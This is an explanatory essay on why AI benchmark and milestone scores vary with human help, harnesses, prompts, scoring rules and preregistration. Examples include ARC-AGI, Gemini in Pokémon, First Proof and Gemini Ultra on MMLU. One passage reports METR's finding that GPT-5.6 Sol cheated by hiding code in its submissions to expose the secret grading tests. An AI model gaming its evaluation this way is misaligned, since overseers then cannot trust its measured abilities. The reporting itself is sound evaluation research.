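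The rules allowed o3 to be trained on the training set, which ARC Prize publishes for that purpose. ARC Prize scores entrants on different puzzles, so o3's result is a proper held-out score. Other entrants could use the same training puzzles, so the training set alone can't explain why o3 did so much better than they did.

Training on ARC puzzles still affects how much o3 can be said to have learned on the spot. Each test puzzle has its own rule, but a system that has practised on hundreds of others knows the format and has seen which kinds of rule are common. The scores support the claim that o3 could solve new ARC puzzles after studying solved ones, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would handle an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, which many people thought the test measured.

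The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored lower, and OpenAI said that it had not trained that version directly on ARC-AGI. The lower score doesn't show how much the training puzzles had helped, because the two versions also differed in other ways. According to ARC Prize, the released model had less computing power available at test time, it could handle images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Some of the puzzles had probably also entered its training data indirectly, since they are public. To isolate the effect of the training puzzles, someone would have to test two versions that differed only in whether they were trained on them.

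### Gemini's tools in Pokémon Blue

In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue, a long adventure game from the 1990s. An independent developer had built the software that connected the model to the game, and kept adjusting its tools during the run.

This was live but indirect help. The developer did not press the buttons, but could see where Gemini got stuck and improve the tools in response. Some changes like this fix a general fault, such as a misread map, and would help in any game, while others help with only one obstacle in one game. A viewer who only knows that Gemini reached the end can't tell how many changes of each kind there were.

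The run showed that Gemini could finish the game while a developer improved its tools, but not that it could do so with a fixed set of tools. In a later run, Gemini did finish with the same tools throughout, in about half the time. However, the developer had shaped those tools by watching Gemini play the same game, much as a team might tune a method on its own test questions. A held-out test would have used the same tools on a different game.

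### Two companies and ten lemmas

People who predict that AI will do research mathematics often don't specify how much human help it will have. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes a loose version of the forecast, in which the tools succeed at some tasks "with some level of human supervision". In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried to be more exact. They published ten lemmas (small theorems used to prove larger ones) from their own unfinished papers, invited anyone to try to prove them, and kept the proofs encrypted for about a week. They wanted to know what AI systems could do "without an expert in the loop" (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026).

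The rules barred people from contributing mathematical ideas, but the organisers neither checked whether entrants complied nor formally graded the answers. They said the exercise was not yet a benchmark. Entrants took very different approaches. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) records a conversation of about 48 hours between one person and several AI models. The two best-known entries came from OpenAI and Google.

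| | OpenAI | Google's Aletheia |
|---|---|---|
| Human input while the system worked | Suggested strategies and passed on expert feedback | None |
| Human choice between answers | Best of a few attempts on some problems | Better of two agents on each problem |
| Problems thought solved at first | 6 | 5 |
| Later count | At least 5 | 6, one of them disputed |

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after hearing from experts. The model was still in training. It solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be.

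Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, were stricter. They pasted in the problems unchanged, and no person intervened until the answers were final. But they ran two agents and used their own expertise to choose which answer to put forward. By their later assessment, one agent had solved four problems and the other five, including the disputed one, and choosing between them raised the total to six. The team thought the rules allowed this selection but warned that it offers "a potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with what the AI can do.

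Feng and colleagues also raise a harder case, in which a reviewer asks the AI to clarify a technical point and it responds with a more rigorous argument. They think this might still count as autonomous if the full transcript is public and the question contains no mathematical ideas. Yet at this level of mathematics, only an expert would know which point to ask about. A reviewer who asks "why does step 3 hold?" adds no mathematics but still shows the system where its proof is weak.

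The counts changed because the proofs were difficult to judge. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had said six answers had a high chance of being correct. The company then withdrew its answer to problem 2. Google's team had emailed the organisers just before the deadline with five problems marked as correct, and later found that its answer to problem 7, which it had guessed was wrong, was right. Five of seven experts accepted the proof for problem 8. The experts largely agreed about the mathematics but differed over whether the proof's sketchy passages needed more than minor revisions. These corrections were enough to reverse the order of the two companies.

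Together, the companies appeared to have solved eight problems, while publicly available models had solved three. In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Howlett (2026) mentions three possible explanations for the gap: better unreleased models, better software around them, or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Nobody has shown that mathematicians gave such help.

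For the next round, the organisers ran every system themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe autonomy as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second. At least one of the four systems they tested passed on seven of the ten new problems. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round, again with no human input. The best system solved nine of the ten problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, and each problem was solved by at least one system. Because the models were newer and the problems different, these results don't show how much the human help mattered in February. They show that AI can now solve most problems of this kind without it.

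### Has a model that read the walkthrough seen a demonstration?

Gemini's training data almost certainly included some of the many fan-written guides to Pokémon Blue. Whether these guides count as demonstrations affects what anyone can claim about how Gemini learned to play.

The argument for calling a written guide a demonstration is that text can supply the same information as a recording. In the cliff problem, an agent must choose the right one of two actions at each of 20 steps. A guide that gives half the answers cuts the expected number of random attempts from about a million (2^20) to about a thousand (2^10). The online videos that VPT learned from were plainly demonstrations, even though they, like the guide, did not record any button presses.

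An incident in the second round of First Proof supports this view. The mathematician Richard Schwartz had recently published a proof of how short a paper Möbius band can be, a question that had been open for almost 50 years. For the test, he posed a variant that the published theorem did not directly cover. He expected that a good graduate student who knew the paper could solve it fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. Three of the four AI systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof. Abouzaid and colleagues report that several answers followed the paper's wording line by line and reused its labels without citing it. The systems could look up papers during the test, so they may not have relied on memory. Either way, the earlier proof helped them much as a recording helps a game-playing agent.

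The case against is that describing a task is different from doing it. A player who reads in a guide to take the left-hand ladder in a cave still has to recognise the cave, walk to the ladder and survive the fights on the way. In the Dreamer 4 experiments, one agent was based on Gemma 3, whose training data presumably included a good deal about Minecraft, including how to make an iron pickaxe. The agent also had thousands of hours of recorded play to learn from. It still made the pickaxe in only 11% of episodes, so knowing the recipe was evidently not the main difficulty.

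Counting everything a model has read as a demonstration would also be impractical, because everything a language model does would then count as done with demonstrations, and the term would no longer distinguish VPT from DreamerV3. We also usually accept that a person who consulted a guide has finished the game.

Whether a text counts as a demonstration or as hand-written knowledge depends on what it contains. A move-by-move log of someone's game and a worked proof of nearly the same theorem are both demonstrations, because they record the task being done. An ordinary walkthrough is closer to hand-written knowledge, because its author has turned experience into instructions. Whichever label is used, a walkthrough rules out the claim that Gemini worked out an unfamiliar game for itself, but it does not cast doubt on the fact that Gemini finished the game.

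Testers can measure how much a model depends on what it has read by changing details that a guide would cover, such as the layout of the caves, and seeing how far performance falls. They can also look for tasks whose solutions nobody has published, though these are hard even for experts to identify. After the first round of First Proof, the organisers learned that a proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 already existed, and that an archived copy of one organiser's website contained a sketch of the proof for problem 1. Scientific American reported that in the organisers' own trials, the public models solved problem 9 but could not fill the gaps in the sketch for problem 1.

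## Prompts, harnesses and scoring rules in language-model tests

Two teams can give the same language model the same test questions and publish very different scores. Training fixes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text, but each team still has to decide what text to put in, how long the model may work and how to score its replies.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
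|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | The question and an instruction to reason step by step |
| Worked examples | None | Five solved questions before the real one |
| Sampled answers | One | 32, with a vote |
| Reasoning effort | A low setting, for quick answers | A high setting, for long reasoning |
| Memory | Only the notes the model writes | The model's full reasoning from earlier steps |
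| Tools | None | A program that runs the model's code |
| Answer extraction | The last number in the reply | The number after an agreed marker |
| Grader | One point for each right answer | The same, with a penalty for wrong ones |

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed several testing choices one at a time on small open models. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 1,319 school mathematics problems once, and Verma scored the saved replies with three programs. Taking the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 90.4%, and taking the number after a marker gave 87.9%. A looser program that searched for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%, because it sometimes took a number from the middle of the working.

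In another experiment, Verma put five worked examples before each of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and changed only the order of the examples. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% over five orders and averaged 54.7%. A team that tried all five and kept the best would have reported a score 15 points above the average. Other models may be much less sensitive to order, and Verma tested only five of the 120 possible orders.

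Even the software that runs a model can affect its score. Verma cites a survey in which changing only this software moved one model's score on the same kind of mathematics problems by up to 16.6 points. Among papers that released no code, only about 36% named the software used.

### Alternative scores and faulty ones

Some low scores come from a broken test. Verma found that Qwen3-8B scored 93.2% on the mathematics problems when its replies were limited to 1,024 tokens, but an implausible 0.08% when they were limited to eight. A limit of 256 tokens gave 51.6%, which looks like a mediocre model's score, although the limit had cut off 59% of the replies. Testers can catch this fault by reporting how many replies reached the limit.

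A fault in the scoring path, the steps from question to score, is harder to see. Verma tested a larger model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways.

| Format of the question | How the program found the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, no worked examples | Read the letter in the model's written reply | 77.2% |
| Chat, five worked examples | Read the letter in the model's written reply | 75.2% |
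| Plain text, five worked examples | Compared the probabilities the model gave to the options | 75.8% |
| Chat | Compared the probabilities of the letters as the first token of the reply | 21.1% |

The last two methods use the probability that a language model gives to every possible next token. If a plain-text question ends with "Answer:", the next token should be a letter, and the most probable letter is the model's choice. In chat format, the model may start with other words, such as "The correct option is". The program then compares the probabilities of the four letters at a point where the model was not about to write any of them, so their ranking is weak evidence of which answer it would have given.

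The 21.1% is therefore the result of a fault, not an alternative estimate. Blind guessing on four options would score 25%, and the same weights got about three-quarters of the questions right by every other method, which a model that didn't know the answers could not have done. The other three scores are real alternatives and differ by only 2 points, so it would be wrong to say that the model's MMLU score lies "between 21% and 77%".

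The same mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6. Smaller errors like these may do more harm than larger ones, because readers can mistake a score that is 12.6 points too low for a sign of a weaker model. Verma recommends reading a small sample of replies by hand before using a scoring path on a new family of models.

Researchers can also choose among scoring rules. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies rules from school testing to 31 language models. Under negative marking, a wrong answer to a question with n options loses 1/(n − 1) of a point, so blind guessing earns nothing on average. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest of a four-option test scores 70% under ordinary marking and 60% under negative marking. Negative marking changed the models' ranking little. Rules that required models to eliminate wrong options, or to try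 again after a mistake, changed the ranking more than rewording the prompt did. Each of these rules is defensible because it rewards an ability that a user might reasonably want.

### Gemini Ultra and the human experts

In December 2023, Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model was the first to reach human-expert performance on MMLU. The company's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives the model's score as 90.04%. The exam's creators had estimated human-expert accuracy at 89.8%.

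To get that score, Google sampled 32 answers to each question, each with its own chain of reasoning. If enough of them agreed, Google used the most common answer. Otherwise, it used the model's most likely answer when responding without reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement using a separate set of validation questions.

Voting helps on questions that a model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. If a model picks the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, a majority vote of 32 independent samples, with ties settled by a coin toss, is right 87% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, the vote is right only 13% of the time. Google's rule avoids relying on narrow majorities, which are the least reliable.

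The report's main table also has scores from the more usual method, in which the model sees five worked examples and answers once.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 sampled answers | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra, by 2.75 points |
| Five worked examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4, by 2.7 points |

The claims that Gemini Ultra outscored GPT-4 and human experts both depended on the choice of method. With the usual method, it scored below GPT-4 and 6 points below the human experts. Sampling 32 answers raised Gemini Ultra's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by only 0.9.

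Google's method was legitimate. Unlike a pass@32 score, the vote doesn't use the correct answers, so anyone willing to pay for 32 samples could do the same. Google also tested GPT-4 with 32 samples and reported all four scores together. But according to the report, Gemini Ultra did best with this method, and Google claimed human-expert performance in the abstract without mentioning the method.

Gemini Ultra also scored only 0.24 points above the estimate for human experts. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so a score near 90% has a standard error of about 0.25 points. A reader could fairly conclude that Gemini Ultra, with 32 attempts and a vote, roughly matched the estimate, but not that it clearly passed it.

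### GPT-6 Astra's twelve scores

OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC Prize's earlier puzzles. In March 2026, ARC Prize released a harder test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The solver plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on whether the solver finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two harnesses. ARC Prize published the results and the cost of each run in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

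| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, standard (nearest $100) | Cost, adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

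The harness mattered more than the effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the second harness than it did at maximum effort in the first. Effort made a large but inconsistent difference in the standard harness, where "none" beat "low" by almost 18 points. In the other harness, all six scores were within 3.2 points of each other. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so differences of a point or so may be luck.

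The second harness, the Provider Adapter, mainly improves the model's memory. Models like Astra produce hidden reasoning before each action. In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves this reasoning from one request to the next. When the history gets too long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

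OpenAI had argued for both settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

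OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9%. In a footnote, OpenAI said that its own harness changed two settings to better match real use and that the changes did not specifically target this test. The same row of the announcement's table listed 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from ARC Prize's standard testing.

TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, and admitted that its own launch coverage had missed this. That comparison reduces Astra's lead from 92 points to 55. Comparing the two models with retained reasoning gives a lead of about 60 points, although Sol's 38.3% comes from a different set of games. The advance was very large in all of these comparisons, but its size depended on the harness.

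OpenAI also reported the highest score from any effort level, according to a note under the tables. TNW reported that a draft sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the score at maximum effort. Using the best score from the six effort levels instead added only 1.3 points.

### Two harnesses, two questions

ARC Prize now reports both figures and regards them as valid measures of different things. The standard harness compares models when they all use the same minimal interface and must decide for themselves what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed.

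It had good reason to be wary of special harnesses. The Decoder reported an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The builders had supplied the strategy. Retained reasoning contains no knowledge of any game, so this objection does not apply to it.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes the same distinction. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

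The comparison with people also involves choices. OpenAI quoted ARC Prize's president as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity, because it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Astra achieved that result with the adapter. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI's engineers estimated in July that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. If the figure is similar for the games in the official test, Astra beat the average tester even in the standard harness, but only at the three highest effort levels.

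By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. This summary page gives only one ARC-AGI-3 figure per entry. For GPT-6 it gives 99.95%, in line with the best adapter result, and omits the 62.7% figure.

### The case for reporting the best setting

For some purposes, the highest score is the right one to report. A safety evaluator checking whether a model could help someone break into a power grid needs to know the best it can do under any realistic setting. If the evaluator tests the model with a clumsy prompt, they may declare it harmless when a user with a better prompt could get that help.

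This is the reasoning behind elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. In guidelines published in 2024, METR, an independent evaluator formerly called ARC Evals and unrelated to ARC Prize, tells testers to use the highest-performing version of the model and its harness. Its reasons are that someone might steal a model and retrain it, that users of a popular model will try many approaches, and that a developer might have adjusted a model to fail the particular tests while keeping the dangerous ability.

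The guidelines sort failures by how easy they are to fix. A "spurious" failure has an easy, general fix, as when a model refuses a task or the harness accidentally cuts off the instructions. Testers may fix the problem and run the task again, or even count the attempt as a success. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. Testers may try to reduce real failures on a set of development tasks, but they must count any that remain in the final test. "Tradeoffs" fall between the two, where a fix for one task may cause problems on others.

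The rules for questioning successes are stricter. Testers who suspect that a success was spurious should change the task and rerun it only if they find a clear bug or if people now find the task much easier than before. The runs they choose to exclude must not lower the total score. This imbalance makes sense when the main danger is underestimating a model, but in a milestone announcement it would inflate the score, much as looking for faults only after bad results does. METR's staff described their recommendations as informed guesses that they had not yet tried in a full evaluation.

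Taking the highest score becomes difficult when the model breaks the rules. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol by its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade it.

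| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is the worst guide to whether Sol can do long software projects, because it counts finding the answers as success. A security team might still want to know whether Sol can find them, but measuring that ability requires a separate test. Discarding those attempts, however, left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

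METR published all three estimates and considered none robust. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Its current practice is therefore more cautious than reporting the strongest version. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 likewise included curves across effort levels instead of a single score.

### Fair comparison and ordinary use

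Different summaries of the same test results can give very different numbers. A safety evaluator wants a model's highest score across all realistic settings. Someone comparing two models wants the difference between their scores under the same setting, or between their highest scores after an equal search for the best setting. A customer wants a model's average score, weighted by how often people use each setting.

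Using the same harness for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, so a harness that discards it may handicap them more than other companies' models. The Decoder asked whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

If each developer uses its best harness, the comparison partly measures who spent more on engineering, so it is not clearly fairer. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 before it cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia. Developers can also try unequal numbers of settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window allowed only one effort level for Opus 5 on this test, while OpenAI reported the best of six for Astra.

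Either the higher or the lower score may better reflect what ordinary users get. Someone who asked Gemini Ultra a question normally got one answer instead of a vote among 32, so 83.7% was probably closer to their experience, although that score relied on five worked examples, which few users supply. For Astra, the higher score is the better guide, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool both retain reasoning and use compaction. A developer who connects to the model without those features would probably get results closer to the lower score.

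Sometimes neither reported score reflects what customers can buy. OpenAI's announcement gave GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5% on a new test of exploiting recent software flaws. In a footnote, OpenAI called this score an artefact of a 300-turn limit that paying customers would not face. Sol scored 11.5% with fewer limits, but TNW reports that this result came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI does not sell.

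## Preregistration: fixing the test before the result

Many of the choices described so far inflate a score only because the team can see results before choosing. Researchers can prevent this by preregistering a study. Before they know the results, they write down their hypotheses, methods and decision rules, and deposit the plan on a website that dates it and prevents later changes. Most sites let researchers keep the plan private until the study is finished, when it becomes public.

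*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces preregistration in its present form to 1974, when the editor of a new parapsychology journal introduced it to make experiments in that field more rigorous. Researchers in medicine and psychology adopted it later. The American registry of clinical trials, opened in 2000, now has over half a million entries.

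A plan can be short. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) reproduces the eight-question form from AsPredicted, a popular preregistration site. Researchers state whether they have already collected any data, what they expect to find, how they will measure it, which conditions they will compare, which analyses they will run, how many observations they will collect and which they will exclude. The last question is for anything else they want to add.

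Søgaard and colleagues note that advocates of preregistration, including Nosek and colleagues in 2018, often say its most important benefit is that it separates confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis, from exploratory research, which looks for one. Suppose a tester tries a model on 20 kinds of task and notices an unusually high score on one of them. If the model is equally good at all 20 and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will typically be about 9 points above the average by chance. The tester has found a hypothesis worth checking, but needs new questions to check it because, according to *Preregistration of exploratory research*, the same data cannot both generate and test a hypothesis.

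Preregistration also removes the best-of-k gain from a milestone score. If a team registers one of five prompts in advance instead of trying all five and keeping the best, it may still pick the best one by luck, but its expected score is the average of the five.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference does not require preregistration. This is a fair point, since a team that privately followed a fixed plan has the same evidence as one that registered it, but outsiders can check the registered plan.

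### Held-out tests and reporting standards

A held-out test hides the questions from the developers, and a preregistration fixes the developers' own choices in advance. Reporting standards, a third safeguard, list what a team should disclose afterwards.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Fitting a method to the test questions | Picking the most flattering measure or threshold after seeing the scores |
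| Preregistration | Changing the measure, threshold or number of runs unnoticed | Practising on the same questions before registering |
| Reporting standard | Leaving readers unaware of the settings | Choosing the settings after seeing the scores, if the team says so |

A held-out test is not enough. In the earlier example about social media re-posts, a researcher could hide the test posts perfectly and still choose the easier question after seeing the scores.

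*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it report the exact model version, the number of runs, the margin of error, the methods used to bring out the model's abilities and how human experts did on the same test. They also report what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must state whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. As worded, a developer could apparently get full credit by answering "no", so the standard requires disclosure but not preregistration.

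McCaslin and colleagues illustrate preregistration with an invented company that sends its criteria to the British and American government testing institutes before the tests begin. Under these criteria, the company will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions are met, such as the model beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks. Without that record, the company could decide after a worrying result that the benchmarks had never mattered much.

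Government testers have begun to endorse preregistration too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan, describes it as best practice for AI evaluations in *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. The guide defines preregistration as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before the testers first set up the model. That definition covers internal approval but does not mention a public or dated record, which outsiders need to compare the plan with the result.

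### Mixed evidence from psychology

If preregistration stops researchers from selecting flattering results, preregistered studies should report smaller effects. In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) compared 93 effects from preregistered publications with 900 drawn at random from other publications. They expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median was 0.16 with preregistration, which explains under 3% of the variation, and 0.36 without, which explains about 13%.

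However, the two groups of studies also differed in other ways. Experiments made up 47% of the preregistered studies but only 20% of the rest, and Schäfer and Schwarz found that typical effects vary greatly between study designs and between branches of psychology. Their preregistered group also included registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist.

Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, made a closer comparison by leaving out registered reports and pairing each of 193 preregistered studies with one that was not preregistered, came from the same year and cited much of the same literature.

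| | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Share of results that were positive | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect (transformed correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Studies that calculated the sample size they needed | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

The difference in effects between preregistered and ordinary papers was not statistically significant, and the share of positive results was almost identical. These findings weaken the case that preregistration curbs selection, but they don't refute it, because the 99% interval for the difference in effects still allowed for a reduction of 0.12. Van den Akker and colleagues also had to count results differently in the two groups, because ordinary papers often don't say which results were meant to test a hypothesis. The preregistered papers had larger samples, which is an advantage, but this may be because careful researchers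 are more likely to preregister.

*Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed 515 studies linking the brain to psychological traits. Only 26 were preregistered, and 21 of those (80.8%) had at least one significant result, compared with 97.1% of the studies without preregistration.

A preregistered plan doesn't restrain researchers who can depart from it unnoticed. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked the first studies to earn a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science*. They began with 38 plans but set aside 11 because they could not tell which document was the final plan or because it lacked basic details such as the analysis or sample size. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 made at least one change without fully disclosing it, most often in the analysis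 or in the rules for excluding data.

Many changes were minor. One team recruited 81 children instead of 80, and said so. But a reader who sees a badge will probably assume that the authors followed the plan, and in most of these studies they did not. The journal had not reviewed the plans.

A more prominent failure involved a study of preregistration itself. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported on 16 new findings from laboratories that had preregistered their work and followed other recommended practices. *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists' views on preregistration, cited the study's 86% replication rate as evidence that such practices can drastically raise the rate at which findings replicate. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted Protzko and colleagues' paper in September 2024. The researchers had stated that they preregistered their analyses, but they had not preregistered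 the ones that supported the paper's main claim. The retraction removes what had looked like strong evidence for the benefits of preregistration, though it does not show that the 16 findings were false.

Another objection, from Szollosi and colleagues (2020) as summarised by van Miltenburg and colleagues, is that preregistration may make research more transparent but does not by itself improve anyone's reasoning or theories. This applies to AI milestones too, since registering a poor test of mathematical ability in advance won't make it a better test.

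### Proposals for machine learning

Van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers in the main archive of language-technology research that mentioned preregistration. They wrote separate preregistration questions for different kinds of study. For an experiment, the researcher specifies the model design, the data, how the data will be split, the settings and the measure of success. For an error analysis, the researcher specifies which mistakes they expect, how they will sample the outputs, how many people will judge them and how they will check that the judges agree. The questions about judges would have been useful in cases such as the First Proof contest, where experts disagreed about whether a proof was complete.

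Søgaard and colleagues replied with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, one for preregistration and one against. The sceptic points out that most language research reuses public datasets, so a researcher has usually seen the data before registering anything. The sceptic also argues that one success is enough to show that a technique can help, but to show that it never helps, a researcher would have to try every setting. Similarly, one failed set-up does not show that AI cannot yet do something, even if the test was preregistered.

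They conclude that preregistration should be compulsory only where a false result could do serious harm, as in legal or medical software. Elsewhere, they think fast replication corrects mistakes more efficiently. They assume that reviewers must approve each plan, which takes much longer than depositing a dated file, so their argument is weaker against preregistration that requires only the file.

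Hofman and colleagues designed a two-part registration plan for prediction research. Before training a model, the researcher registers the question, the outcome to predict, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. Before opening the test data, the researcher registers the finished model and any changes to the first part. The researcher is free to experiment between the two registrations.

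In one study, six doctoral students tried out a preregistration form in 90-minute sessions, each of which included an introduction and a closing interview. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome questions. Several had trouble committing, and the organisers had to remind them to name one method instead of a range. One student later came to prefer another way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one. When the organisers asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six described steps that involved going back to the test data. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the plan improved anyone's work, but it suggests that people will not learn from a form alone why they should use the test data only once.

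### Vaccaro's template for AI agents

Vaccaro wrote a template for behavioural experiments on AI agents, in which a researcher can cheaply vary almost everything. The researcher records:

- the exact model version, date of access, sampling settings and limits on length, time and retries
- the full wording of every prompt
- the pilot tests, including how many prompts and which models the researcher tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis
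- which analyses are confirmatory, with the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it
- what to do with refusals and garbled answers, and which model and prompt will grade the replies
- every model, prompt and setting in any check of robustness, with a commitment to report them all
- which outputs and code the researcher will share
- a statement that data collection has not begun

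The template also allows conditional plans. For example, a researcher might specify that the model will get 500 more tokens of context if its accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and harder questions if it is above 90%.

Vaccaro's anchoring experiment shows the need for such detail. It combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the arbitrary number and the answer, three ways of presenting that number, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. Each produced an index on which 0 means the number had no effect and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, meaning the number pushed estimates away from it, to above 1.

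A researcher could pick three models that all showed the human pattern and present them as proof that the finding was robust. Six models give 20 possible sets of three. Registering three models before testing them and reporting the results for all three prevents this selection.

However, the full range overstates how much a typical choice matters. If 2,430 results differed only by chance, the highest and lowest would typically each lie about 3.5 standard deviations from the average. Vaccaro offers the experiment as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models are prone to anchoring.

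Vaccaro argues that published code reproduces only the version of an experiment the researcher kept. It doesn't include the prompts and models the researcher tried and dropped. Vaccaro is replying to some machine-learning researchers who think publishing code is a sufficient safeguard because anyone can then rerun the experiment.

### A one-page plan for the Minecraft diamond

Suppose a team wants to claim that its agent has learned to obtain a diamond in Minecraft. An invented plan might look like this.

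| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | Agents trained by our method, without human recordings, mine a diamond in at least 10% of new worlds |
| Work so far | 14 pilot runs, listed in an attachment; the best agent succeeded in 12% of games |
| Game version | Minecraft 1.16.5, run through MineRL 1.0; each game lasts 30 minutes |
| Permitted changes | A smaller picture, single commands for crafting, and an action that holds a key down for a chosen time; blocks take the normal time to break, and nobody reloads a saved game |
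| Rewards | One point for each of 12 items on the way to the diamond, in training only |
| Data | No recordings, written guides or previously trained models |
| Tuning budget | 20 more training runs, in worlds reserved for development; then we freeze all settings |
| Seeds | Training seeds 1 to 10, with 100 million steps each; the final version of every agent takes the test |
| Human help | None after the freeze, except to restart a crashed machine; we log each restart |
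| Test | Each agent plays 100 new worlds once; an outside tester draws the worlds after training ends |
| Judge | The game's log must show that the agent mined the diamond and picked it up; diamonds from chests do not count |
| Success rate | At least 100 successes in the 1,000 games |
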